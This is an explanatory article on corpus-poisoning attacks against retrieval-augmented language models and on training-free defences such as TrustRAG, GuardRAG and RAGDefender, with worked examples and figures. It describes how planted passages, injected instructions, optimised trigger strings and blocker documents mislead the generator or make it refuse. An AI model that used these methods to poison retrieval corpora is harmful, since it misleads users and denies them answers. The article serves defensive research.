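# Training-free plug-in defences for retrieval-augmented language models, and whether they work across models

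## How does a retrieval-augmented model work, and how can planted documents mislead it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a large language model, which then writes an answer. Without them, the model can draw only on its training, so it lacks information about later events, handles some fields poorly and sometimes produces made-up answers. Fetched documents reduce these problems, and the model doesn't need retraining when the facts change. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use RAG, and many companies run RAG systems over their own files.

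The model's answer depends on the documents it retrieves, and in many systems outsiders can write some of them by editing Wikipedia, posting reviews or publishing web pages. Someone who plants a suitable text can change the answer without touching the model, an attack called corpus poisoning. Researchers have proposed a series of defences, many of which need no training and sit between the search step and the model. Their designers tend to present them as general. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes its defence as a module that fits any open or closed language model. Whether a defence can be that general depends on what the planted text does at each step of the system.

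### From the question to the answer

When a user asks "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a stock example in this field, the system searches a corpus that may contain millions of short texts. An encoder has already turned each text into an embedding, a vector that represents it, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The retriever turns the question into a vector as well and compares it with every document in the corpus. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, expresses the score of a document D as σ(E(q), E(D)), where q is the question, E is the encoder and σ is a similarity function, usually the cosine or the dot product. The retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores, and many experiments set k to five.

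Those documents and the question go into a prompt for the generator, the language model that writes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical prompt, with instructions to give a short answer based on the given contexts and to reply "I don't know" if they do not contain the answer. Given five genuine texts about OpenAI, the generator answers "Sam Altman".

None of these steps checks whether a document is true or who wrote it. The retriever measures how close a document is in meaning to the question, and the prompt tells the generator to rely on whatever the retriever returned. The system therefore treats a planted text that names Tim Cook the same way it treats a news report.

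### What the attacker needs

In the threat model of Zou and colleagues, which *TrustRAG* largely adopts, an attacker picks target questions, chooses a false answer for each, and adds a few texts per question to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the generator. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. Getting the texts into the corpus is relatively easy. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

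Other papers grant the attacker more. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, allow repeated queries to the live system and repeated edits to the planted document. Zhou and colleagues assume access to the database, the retriever and the weights of open models. (An attacker who has also studied the defence is a harder opponent still.)

Whatever the attacker knows, a planted text must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must rank the text among the top k, and once it is in the prompt, it must lead the generator to give the attacker's answer. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. The text closest to a question is the question itself, so a document that only repeats "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" will easily reach the prompt but won't change the answer, because it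 names nobody. A fluent false report naming Tim Cook as CEO might well change the answer, but better matches may keep it out of the top five.

In February 2024, they solved this by writing the two parts separately and joining them. For the part that has to change the generator's answer, they gave GPT-4 the question and the false answer and asked for a passage of about 30 words from which that answer would follow. For the OpenAI question, GPT-4 wrote a short news item in which Cook, known for his leadership at Apple, joins OpenAI as its CEO. They then gave the passage to the model as its only context. If the reply was anything other than "Tim Cook", GPT-4 wrote another passage; on average, one to three calls were enough. For the part that has to get the text retrieved, they copied the target question in front of the passage, and a defender can look for that copy. An attacker with the retriever's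 weights can instead start from the question and swap tokens until the similarity rises, which takes about 26 seconds per text.

They tried this on three question-answering datasets to which later papers keep returning, each with its own corpus:

- Natural Questions (NQ) has 3,452 questions over 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia.
- HotpotQA has 7,405 questions over 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia, and its questions call for facts from more than one text.
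- MS MARCO has 6,980 questions over 8.8 million web documents collected with the Bing search engine.

The experiment used 100 questions from each dataset and planted five texts per question. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions for which the output gives the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the ASR was 97% on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. With seven other generators, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, it was between 88% and 97% on NQ. Of 1,000 untargeted questions, 0.3% had a planted text in the prompt, and no answer changed.

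Only five of the 2.7 million texts were planted, but the retriever returned just five documents per question, and on NQ 96% of those were planted, so the generator received little other text. The same experiments also tested each part of the planted text alone. On NQ, the copied question alone always reached the prompt but succeeded only 3% of the time, while the passage alone filled about half of the retrieved places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the passage alone succeeded every time, so the copied question was not needed there.

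### Four kinds of planted text

A planted text of the *PoisonedRAG* kind states a false fact in ordinary prose, and the generator repeats it because the prompt tells it to answer from the documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this with an attack called CorruptRAG, whose text also discredits the correct answer. In one example, the text copies the question, says that many outdated sources give Sam Altman, the correct answer, and then states that the latest data confirm Tim Cook. Such a text is hard to spot because it contains no command to the model. In the paper's test on NQ, a language model asked to detect attacks flagged 95% of the cases that contained a command and 10% of the CorruptRAG cases.

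An injected instruction is a command placed in a document, such as a command to output "Tim Cook" when asked for the CEO of OpenAI. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through a document rather than the user's message. It works because language models tend to follow instructions anywhere in the prompt. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 62% on NQ and 93% on HotpotQA when the command included the target question. Success depends on the generator, though. Developers can train a model to give instructions in retrieved text a lower priority, or add a warning to the prompt. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a warning in the prompt cut the ASR of injected instructions from 78% to 63% and left that of the main version of CorruptRAG at 94%.

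Some attacks target only the retriever. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered texts token by token until their embeddings lay close to those of many questions at once. The resulting gibberish is retrieved often, but Zou and colleagues found that such texts took 99% of the retrieved places on NQ and produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. To control the answer as well, an attacker can put an optimised string in front of a false passage. The string can also be tuned so that the retriever returns the document only when a question contains a certain word. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three of these trigger-based attacks, all meant to make the model refuse to answer. These attacks require the retriever's weights but not advance knowledge of the question. Success on NQ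 ranged from 99% for one attack to zero for another, so the category is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

A blocker document makes the system refuse to answer. Shafran and colleagues showed that a single planted blocker can make a system decline a question it would otherwise have answered, by claiming that it lacks information or that an answer would be harmful or misleading. Such an attack is hard to notice, because language models often refuse anyway and a reader cannot fact-check a missing answer. One way to write a blocker is to include an instruction to refuse, which worked on up to 90% of NQ questions. Another method starts with a copy of the question followed by 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, queries the system with each version, and keeps the one whose reply is closest to the desired refusal.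 The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries per blocker. Tested on six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this method blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the dataset, the retriever and the type of refusal. Blockers made for one of these models rarely worked on another, with a best transfer rate of 19%.

### One planted document or a majority

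The number of planted documents retrieved matters as much as how they are written. Zou and colleagues fixed the retrieved set at five texts and varied how many were planted. On NQ, the ASR was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Two planted texts are enough for the attack to succeed most of the time because they can match or outnumber the honest texts that bear on the question. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the top five texts for 50 NQ questions, most questions had fewer than three texts that supported the correct answer.

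CorruptRAG works with one planted text per question. With that limit on NQ, the black-box form of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded between 52% and 69% of the time across four OpenAI models, while the main version of CorruptRAG succeeded between 89% and 97% of the time. A defence that relies on planted texts outnumbering the genuine ones or resembling one another has no such pattern to detect when there is only one. A defence that takes a vote among the documents fails in the opposite case, when planted texts are in the majority.

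Adding texts with the correct answer to the corpus makes attacks less successful. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, *PoisonedRAG* had an ASR of 62% on NQ, which fell to 11% when they added such texts. (The 62% is not comparable with the 97% from 2024, because the two papers score answers differently.) A variant of CorruptRAG, in which a language model rewrites the note as a passage of knowledge, still reached 50% on the enlarged corpus. Retrieving more documents helps less. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts per question on HotpotQA, about a tenth of them planted, *PoisonedRAG* still succeeded on 41% of the questions.

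### How researchers score attacks and defences

ASR and accuracy (ACC), the share of questions answered correctly, are common measures of the whole system's answers. Two other common measures describe how a filter handles documents. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker targets 100 questions, the retriever returns five documents for each, and two of every five are planted. The filter then receives 200 poisoned and 300 harmless documents.

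| Measure | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20 of 200 poisoned documents got through | 10% |
| False-positive rate | The filter removed 45 of 300 harmless documents | 15% |
| ASR | 12 of 100 answers named the attacker's choice | 12% |
| ACC | 70 of 100 answers were correct | 70% |

ASR and accuracy do not add up to 100% because the other 18 answers were refusals or other wrong answers. A miss rate of 10% can expose more than a tenth of the questions, since the 20 surviving documents may belong to 20 different questions, a fifth of the total. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR alone does not show that a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the task of a defence as lowering ASR while keeping accuracy above a set floor.

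Many papers count an attack as successful if the attacker's phrase occurs anywhere in the output. Zou and colleagues did this and then checked the results by hand. For GPT-4 on NQ, phrase matching gave a success rate of 97% and the manual check gave 92%. In one case, a planted text contained the claim that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this but added that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber had composed it, and phrase matching still counted the attack as successful. Phrase matching can also miss successful attacks, as when the target answer is "2" and the model writes "two". False successes matter more for defences, because a generator that quotes a planted claim in order to reject it will be scored as if the attack had worked.

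Refusals are harder to score because models word them in many ways. When Shafran and colleagues asked a jammed system how many seasons the series *Goliath* had, it replied at length that its context did not contain the number. The reply's embedding similarity was 0.78 to the correct answer but only 0.34 to the refusal the attacker had aimed for. They therefore asked GPT-4 whether each reply answered the question, and searched for the words "I don't know" as a second check. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues also uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score both ASR and accuracy.

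## What does "training-free" mean, and why do people want such defences?

A training-free defence changes no weights in the retriever or the generator and fits no new model. A plug-in defence is added to an existing RAG system without replacing either component. Papers tend to use the two terms together, but a defence can be one without being the other. For example, replacing an embedding-based retriever with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the keywords they share with the question, requires no training but isn't a plug-in. A classifier trained to spot false documents and placed in front of an unchanged generator is a plug-in, but it isn't training-free.

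### Three meanings of generality

When researchers call a defence general, they may mean that it changes no weights, that it needs no tuning, or that it works equally well with every model. A reader can check the first claim from the description of the method. To check the second, the reader usually has to look in the appendix, where researchers tend to list their thresholds, and checking the third requires experiments.

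TrustRAG, the defence of Zhou and colleagues, changes no weights, but someone still has to choose its settings. Its first stage removes retrieved documents that are too similar to one another. Zhou and colleagues used thresholds of 0.85 for the cosine similarity of embeddings and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. When they varied the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and the second from 0.20 to 0.30, the filter's detection score changed by no more than 1.3%, so small errors in the thresholds do little harm, at least on their data. The choice of encoder matters more. On NQ questions with no planted text, the filter kept 88% of the documents with the BGE encoder and 74% with BERT.

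*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) went further towards removing the tuning. It groups retrieved documents whose embeddings lie close together and removes the most suspicious group, setting the distance threshold for grouping separately for each question. A fixed threshold performed poorly. At 0.4, GuardRAG missed 46% of the poisoned documents on HotpotQA and 82% on MS MARCO. At 0.6, it missed only 17% on MS MARCO, but the share of harmless documents it wrongly removed there rose from 7% to 24%. With a separate threshold for each question, it missed 5% of the poisoned documents on MS MARCO and wrongly removed 10% of the harmless ones.

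Even so, GuardRAG caps the calculated distance at a value derived from data. Jiao and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, retrieved ten clean documents per question, and averaged the distances between all pairs. They multiplied the average, 0.877, by 0.8 to be cautious, which gave a cap of about 0.702. If the distance for a question exceeds the cap, GuardRAG forms no groups and so removes none. The 300 questions do not overlap with the test questions, but they come from the same three benchmarks.

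One of the paper's examples shows that a small change in this number can change which documents are removed. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the distance was 0.697, just under the cap. GuardRAG put five poisoned and four genuine documents into one group and removed all nine. With a factor of 0.79 instead of 0.8, the cap would have been 0.693 and all nine would have reached the generator.

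This kind of calibration is still much less demanding than training, since it needs a few hundred questions and no examples of attacks. But an operator with a medical or legal corpus has to either repeat the calibration or assume that distances in that corpus are similar.

On the third claim, a defence such as TrustRAG may connect to any open or closed model but not protect them all equally well. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on MS MARCO against the white-box form of *PoisonedRAG*. The filter removed the same 87% of poisoned documents with every generator, but the attack success rate was 10% with GPT-5 and 20% with both Llama 2 models.

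### Why operators want to avoid training

Many operators cannot train their generator. A customer of a closed model can send it text and receive text back, but the provider keeps the weights. Some providers offer fine-tuning, but they decide which models it covers and on what terms. An operator who cannot train the generator may still be able to train the retriever, or a separate detector that sits in front of the generator.

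Training also needs examples of attacks. For Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, a language model rewrote genuine passages in three ways: by adding made-up facts, by reversing key facts, and by inserting misleading steps of reasoning. This gave them 300 poisoned passages for NQ and 3,700 for NFCorpus, a medical and scientific collection. They warn that a retriever trained on these may learn to recognise only these three kinds. (An unrelated defence, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), is also called RAGuard.)

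Labelled examples may not be enough to train a reliable detector, even for the attacks they cover. Kumar and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to tell genuine passages from poisoned ones. On NQ, about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned, but it missed more than three quarters of the poisoned ones. Many of the poisoned passages are rewrites so close to the original in wording and style that the text alone contains little evidence of poisoning.

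A training-free defence can have a similar problem, because its designers also looked at particular attacks. GuardRAG relies on planted texts lying closer to one another than to harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues found this pattern in 896 of 900 cases from three attacks. But the pattern doesn't help against a single planted text, as in CorruptRAG, and they accept that it may be too weak when few poisoned documents are retrieved.

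Another reason is that providers often release new models. A company that has fine-tuned its generator to resist poisoned documents must repeat the work for each new model it adopts, but it can keep a plug-in. This is only an argument against training the *generator*, because a trained retriever or a separate trained classifier can also stay in place when the generator changes. Whichever defence the company uses, it should check the results again with the new model.

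### What training buys

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared a trained detector with an untrained one on the same generator. They replaced the correct answer in some of the documents retrieved for NQ questions with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. Their method, Discern-and-Answer, adds a classifier to FiD, an open model that encodes each document separately and then writes an answer from all the encodings. The classifier is a single layer that predicts from a document's encoding whether that document contains false content.

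They trained the whole model at once, by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. L_bce penalises wrong verdicts on individual documents. L_contra contrasts a question's altered documents with its originals, which keeps the more numerous originals from dominating what the model learns. Because the training also adjusts the encoder, the encodings start to reflect whether a document was altered, and altered documents have less influence on the answer.

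Hong and colleagues then tried two defences on GPT-3.5, a closed model. In one, they instructed it to find and ignore the altered documents. In the other, they added the trained classifier's predictions to its prompt. The table shows the percentage of NQ test questions answered with an exact match, by the share of retrieved documents that were altered.

| Model and defence | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
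|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, no defence | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with the trained classifier | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5, no defence | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, told to find altered documents | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5, given the classifier's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

For FiD, training added four to six points under attack and lowered the score on clean documents by almost nothing. For GPT-3.5, the instruction alone, which is the training-free option, added at most 2.6 points, while the classifier's verdicts added between 3.1 and 4.4. The classifier was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting altered documents. When a quarter of the documents were altered, it caught 65% of them, and 96% of the documents it flagged had been altered. GPT-3.5 caught 51%, and only 32% of the documents it flagged had been altered.

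But with 35% of the documents altered, GPT-3.5 did better with no documents (36.8%) than with the documents and the classifier's verdicts. The model is also several generations old, and a current one might judge documents much better without help. Because swapped names are a fairly artificial kind of falsehood, Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a more realistic set of contradictory documents. On overfitting, they report that a classifier trained only on NQ could still distinguish altered documents on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset.

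In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo propose a training-free filter, RAGDefender, and criticise Discern-and-Answer for using up to about 42 GB of GPU memory in fine-tuning and for not being adaptable. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues had already moved the classifier's verdicts from FiD to GPT-3.5 without retraining anything. The 42 GB is also needed only for fine-tuning. By Kim and colleagues' own figures, Discern-and-Answer needs about 5 GB once trained, while RobustRAG, a defence that requires no training, uses up to about 34 GB whenever it runs.

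The evidence for training the retriever is weaker. RAGuard has two layers, and the first is a small open encoder that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned to rank genuine passages above poisoned ones. Each training example consists of a question q, a genuine passage d⁺ and a passage d⁻ that should rank lower. In 30% of the examples, d⁻ is a poisoned rewrite of d⁺, and in the rest it is a random clean passage. The loss is

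max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2),

where s is cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero only when the genuine passage is closer to the question than the other one by at least 0.2.

Kumar and colleagues state in their abstract that this training reduces attack success, but in their full results on NQ it does so at only one of four poisoning levels. They consider only questions for which a poisoned passage was retrieved, and they count an attack as successful when a poisoned passage outranks the genuine one and misleads the generator. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

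| Share of passages poisoned | Questions counted | Successes, ordinary retriever | Successes, fine-tuned retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

Each difference is only a few questions, and each condition was run only once, so the results don't show that the training made things worse, but they give little support for the claimed benefit. On NFCorpus, with 2,481 questions, the success rate barely changed, from 0.8% to 0.7%.

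The training did improve ordinary search on NQ. With 10% of the passages poisoned, the genuine passage was among the top five for 32% of the questions, up from 26%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages answer the training questions, which could explain some of the gain. After fine-tuning a retriever, the operator also has to encode the whole corpus again, because the new encoder produces different vectors.

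Other researchers train the generator. Tran and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune it on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant and false documents, so that it learns which to ignore. Other methods they describe teach it when to rely on what it learned in training rather than on a document. Both kinds could in principle help even with a single well-written falsehood, but they are the hardest for an operator to use with a closed generator.

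### What a defence must be able to read

Some training-free defences need more from the generator than its answer, so they do not work with every service. A defence's access level is what it must be able to read from the model.

GuardRAG needs only the text of the retrieved documents, which it embeds with its own encoder, so it can run in front of a closed model such as GPT-5. RobustRAG also needs the text the generator produces, because it gets a separate answer from each document and then combines the answers. The second stage of TrustRAG, which prompts the generator to weigh the documents against its internal knowledge, needs this text too.

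The second layer of RAGuard removes one document at a time and compares the answers. It also needs the probabilities of the generated tokens. Kumar and colleagues call it a black-box filter, which is fair in that it doesn't access the model's internals, but its score can't be calculated if a service returns only text. They ran it with GPT-4o-mini, so at least one closed model provides the probabilities it needs.

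Some defences need access to a model's internals. Tran and colleagues describe a filter that drops documents that receive abnormal attention from the generator, and detectors that monitor the generator's internal states. They also describe GMTP, which uses the retriever's gradients to find the words that make a document score highly for a question. GMTP can therefore protect a closed generator, as long as the operator has the retriever's weights.

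| What the defence reads | Which closed services can meet it | Which defences need it |
|---|---|---|
| Document text and embeddings | All, since the generator supplies nothing | Filters that compare documents, such as GuardRAG and the first stage of TrustRAG |
| Generator text | All, usually at the price of extra calls | Defences that question the generator or combine its answers, such as RobustRAG and the second stage of TrustRAG |
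| Token probabilities | Only those that return them, as GPT-4o-mini did for Kumar and colleagues | Defences that measure the generator's uncertainty, such as the second layer of RAGuard |
| Attention or internal states of the generator | None that offer only text and token probabilities | Attention filters and detectors that monitor internal states |
| Gradients of the retriever | Any closed generator, but not a closed retriever | Filters that look for words planted to raise a document's rank, such as GMTP |

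An operator who runs an open model on their own hardware has every level of access. With closed services, switching generators can remove a level. For example, a defence that relies on token probabilities won't work with a service that doesn't return them, even though the defence needs no training.

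## How do filters that never consult the generator work?

Some filters decide what to remove only by comparing the retrieved documents with one another. RAGDefender, GuardRAG and the first stage of TrustRAG all work this way, relying on the observation that texts written to push the same false answer tend to lie close together in embedding space.

Poisoned passages tend to resemble each other because of how attackers write them. In *PoisonedRAG*, one language model writes all the passages for a question from the same false answer. Zhou and colleagues note that the attacker varies them by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. The passages therefore make the same claim about the same names, often in similar sentences. Genuine documents on a question come from different writers, and one may be a biography while another mentions the fact in passing.

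Jiao and colleagues found this pattern in 896 of 900 cases. They produced the cases by running three attacks on 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO: the black-box and white-box forms of *PoisonedRAG*, and PoisonCraft, which adds frequent keywords and an optimised string to a fixed template. In each case, they compared the average distance among the poisoned documents with the average distance between poisoned and harmless ones. In 862 cases, GuardRAG's clustering also put every poisoned document in a single group.

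The pattern is nearly always present, but it can be weak. The four exceptions all came from the white-box form of *PoisonedRAG* on MS MARCO, where the two averages were 0.52 and 0.63, compared with 0.22 and 0.81 for PoisonCraft on HotpotQA.

Kim and colleagues report a much wider gap for MS MARCO, with an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among harmless ones. For vectors of length 1, distance d and cosine similarity c are related by d = √(2 − 2c), so these values correspond to distances of roughly 0.22 and 1.18. Jiao and colleagues measured distances of 0.38 and 0.68 on the same dataset with black-box *PoisonedRAG*. The two teams used different encoders (Stella and BGE) and different passages, so a distance threshold chosen in one system can't simply be copied into another.

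### TrustRAG: two clusters and a check on wording

The first stage of TrustRAG turns the retrieved documents into embeddings and divides them into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats this until no document changes group. It is looking for the division that makes this sum small:

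Σ ‖h_i − μ(i)‖²,

where h_i is the embedding of document i and μ(i) is the centre of its group. Zhou and colleagues use two groups because they expect one tight group of planted texts and one looser group of everything else. With more groups, K-means would split the ordinary documents as well, and the filter would need extra rules for merging them.

K-means always returns two groups, even if nobody has planted anything. A filter that removed the tighter group every time would throw away genuine documents on every question. TrustRAG therefore also checks how similar the documents in a group are, using the cosine and ROUGE-L thresholds given earlier. In its common form, the ROUGE-L score of texts x and y is

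2 × LCS(x, y) / (|x| + |y|),

where |x| and |y| are their lengths in words and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" has seven words and "Tim Cook became the CEO of OpenAI in 2024" has nine. They share six words in order, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A planted text and a genuine one usually share much less wording. If K-means happens to put them together, the low score stops TrustRAG from removing the group.

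Zhou and colleagues tested the filter with the SimCSE encoder on NQ questions with no planted text. It kept 85% of the documents with the ROUGE-L check and 53% without it.

The table shows how the first stage performed on NQ as the number of planted texts per question rose. F1 combines the share of poisoned documents that the filter removed with the share of removed documents that were poisoned, and 100 is perfect. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B.

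| Planted texts | F1 | Harmless documents kept | ASR, no defence | ASR, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 86% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.9 | 89% | 93% | 2% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 92% | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 92.6 | 92% | 98% | 19% |
| 5 | 97.5 | – | 98% | 6% |

With two or more planted texts, the filter finds most of them. The rise in ASR at four planted texts also appears on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and the reason isn't obvious. With five planted texts, the filter removes nearly everything the retriever returned, but the generator still answered 67% of the questions correctly. Llama answers 70% of them with no documents at all, so much of the filter's good result here comes from what the model already knows. The model would be much less able to answer questions about a recent event or a company's own files without documents.

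### RAGDefender: count the planted texts, then pick them

RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then tries to identify them. Kim and colleagues use one estimation method for datasets whose questions need a single passage, such as NQ and MS MARCO, and a second for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages.

For single-passage questions, RAGDefender divides the passages into two groups by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every passage on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It then has to decide whether the planted passages are the smaller group or the larger one. To do so, it uses TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in a passage but don't appear in most of the others. It takes the five words with the highest scores across the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain more than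 half of them. Kim and colleagues reason that an attacker has to repeat certain keywords, so these are probably the planted passages. If n is the number of retrieved passages, n_min is the size of the smaller group and T is the number of passages with the keywords, the estimate is

N = n_min if T ≤ n/2, and N = n − n_min otherwise.

For HotpotQA, RAGDefender calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to all the others. It counts a passage as planted if its mean is above the average of all the means and its median is above the median of all the medians. At most half of any set of numbers can lie above its median, so this rule can't count more than half of the passages as planted. If eight of ten passages are planted, the estimate can't exceed five, and at least three of the eight will reach the generator.

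To pick the passages, RAGDefender ranks all pairs by cosine similarity and keeps the top N(N − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form, or one pair if N is 1. Each passage then gets a score:

f_i = Σ sgn(s_ij) · s_ij²,

where the sum runs over the top pairs that include passage i, s_ij is the similarity of the pair, and sgn keeps its sign. RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

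Suppose the retriever returns three planted passages, A, B and C, which name Tim Cook as CEO of OpenAI, and two genuine ones, D and E. The clustering wrongly puts A, B and D in one group and C and E in the other, so n_min is 2. Most of the top words occur only in the three planted passages, and since three is more than half of five, the filter estimates that 5 − 2 = 3 passages are planted. The three most similar pairs are AB at 0.95, AC at 0.93 and BC at 0.92. Passage A scores 0.95² + 0.93², or about 1.77, B scores 1.75 and C scores 1.71, while D and E score zero. The filter removes A, B and C despite the wrong grouping, because it used the clustering only for the count.

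Kim and colleagues tested the grouping and picking steps separately and together on NQ, with six planted passages for every harmless one. Averaged over six generators, the ASR was 34% with grouping alone, 52% with picking alone, and 5% with both. To test picking alone, they fixed the count at half of the passages.

RAGDefender's estimate of the number of planted passages is fairly accurate, at least on NQ. With 20 planted passages and five harmless ones, it estimated 21.4 planted passages on average and detected 94% of the 20. It therefore removed about 19 planted passages, which implies that it also removed two or three of the five harmless ones. The generator can still answer if the one useful passage remains.

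### GuardRAG: a threshold for each question

GuardRAG starts by retrieving twice as many documents as usual, ten instead of five. If two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it drops the one with the lower rank. It then embeds the rest as vectors of length 1 and finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour:

δ_j = min ‖h_j − h_t‖ over all t ≠ j.

Planted texts should have small values of δ, because each has a near copy in the set. To find where the small values end, GuardRAG sorts them and looks for the largest gap between two consecutive values. The threshold is the midpoint of that gap:

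τ = (δ₍ⱼ₎ + δ₍ⱼ₊₁₎) / 2,

where j is the position just before the gap. If τ is above the cap of about 0.702, GuardRAG removes no group. Otherwise it runs agglomerative clustering, measures the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members, and stops merging when the closest two groups are further apart than τ.

For example, six documents might have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.20, 0.20, 0.22, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66. The largest gap between consecutive values is 0.38, between 0.22 and 0.60, so the threshold is their midpoint, 0.41. The two documents at 0.20 are each other's nearest neighbours and merge first. If the third document is 0.22 from one of them and 0.24 from the other, its average distance to the pair is 0.23, so it joins them. The other three have no neighbour closer than 0.60, so they stay alone. The merged group is the only one with at least three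 documents, the minimum GuardRAG considers, so GuardRAG removes it and passes the other three documents to the generator.

When several groups are large enough, GuardRAG removes only the one with the highest suspicion score:

S = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) · 1/(σ + ε).

Here q is the embedding of the question, μ is the centre of the group, |C| is the number of documents in it, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A group scores highly if it is close to the question, large and compact.

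A group's compactness usually affects its score more than its size does. Halving the average distance from the group's centre doubles the score, while adding a fourth member to a group of three raises it by only 16%. Suppose a planted group of three has an average distance of 0.13, a harmless group of four has 0.25, and both have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the question. With natural logarithms, the planted group scores about 9.1 and the harmless one about 5.5.

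One of the paper's own cases works the same way. The question is what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992, and the correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper. Five planted texts contained the answer "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances ranged from 0.319 to 0.362, and those of the five other documents started at 0.611, which gave a threshold of 0.486. GuardRAG removed the planted texts, and the generator answered correctly even though only one of the remaining documents contained the answer.

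Jiao and colleagues ran an ablation, switching off parts of the method to gauge how much each step contributes. They tested on HotpotQA with three planted texts and Llama 2 13B.

| Set-up | Documents retrieved | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| No filter | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| Clustering and removal only | 5 | 8% | 60% |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 86% |

Retrieving more documents had almost no effect without the filter. Clustering and removal produced most of the fall in ASR, but removing three of five documents leaves the generator with two, often too few for a HotpotQA question. Retrieving ten leaves about seven, and accuracy was 26 points higher. An operator who adds the clustering step but keeps the usual five documents shouldn't expect the paper's accuracy.

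The choice of clustering method also matters. Kim and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both found that DBSCAN, which forms groups wherever documents are dense, did much worse than agglomerative clustering. On NQ, with four planted passages for each harmless one, RAGDefender had an average ASR of 44% with DBSCAN, 16% with K-means and 6% with agglomerative clustering. On MS MARCO, GuardRAG wrongly removed 48% of the harmless documents with DBSCAN and 10% with agglomerative clustering.

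### Why a single planted text passes

All of these filters look for a group, which a single planted text doesn't form. If the attacker in the six-document example had planted only one text, the nearest-neighbour distances might be 0.52, 0.52, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66. The largest gap would give a threshold of 0.56. The two documents at 0.52 would merge, but a pair is below GuardRAG's minimum of three, so all six documents would reach the generator. Two planted texts would also pass unless a harmless document joined them, and two are often enough for a successful attack.

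Pairs of similar genuine documents are common, so lowering GuardRAG's minimum group size to two would expose many more genuine documents to removal, and it still wouldn't catch a text on its own.

RAGDefender may remove a genuine passage and keep the planted one. On NQ and MS MARCO, its formula always estimates at least one planted passage, because the smaller of two groups can't be empty. If the estimate is exactly one and is correct, RAGDefender finds the most similar pair of passages and removes one of the two. The planted passage therefore stays whenever both passages in that pair are genuine.

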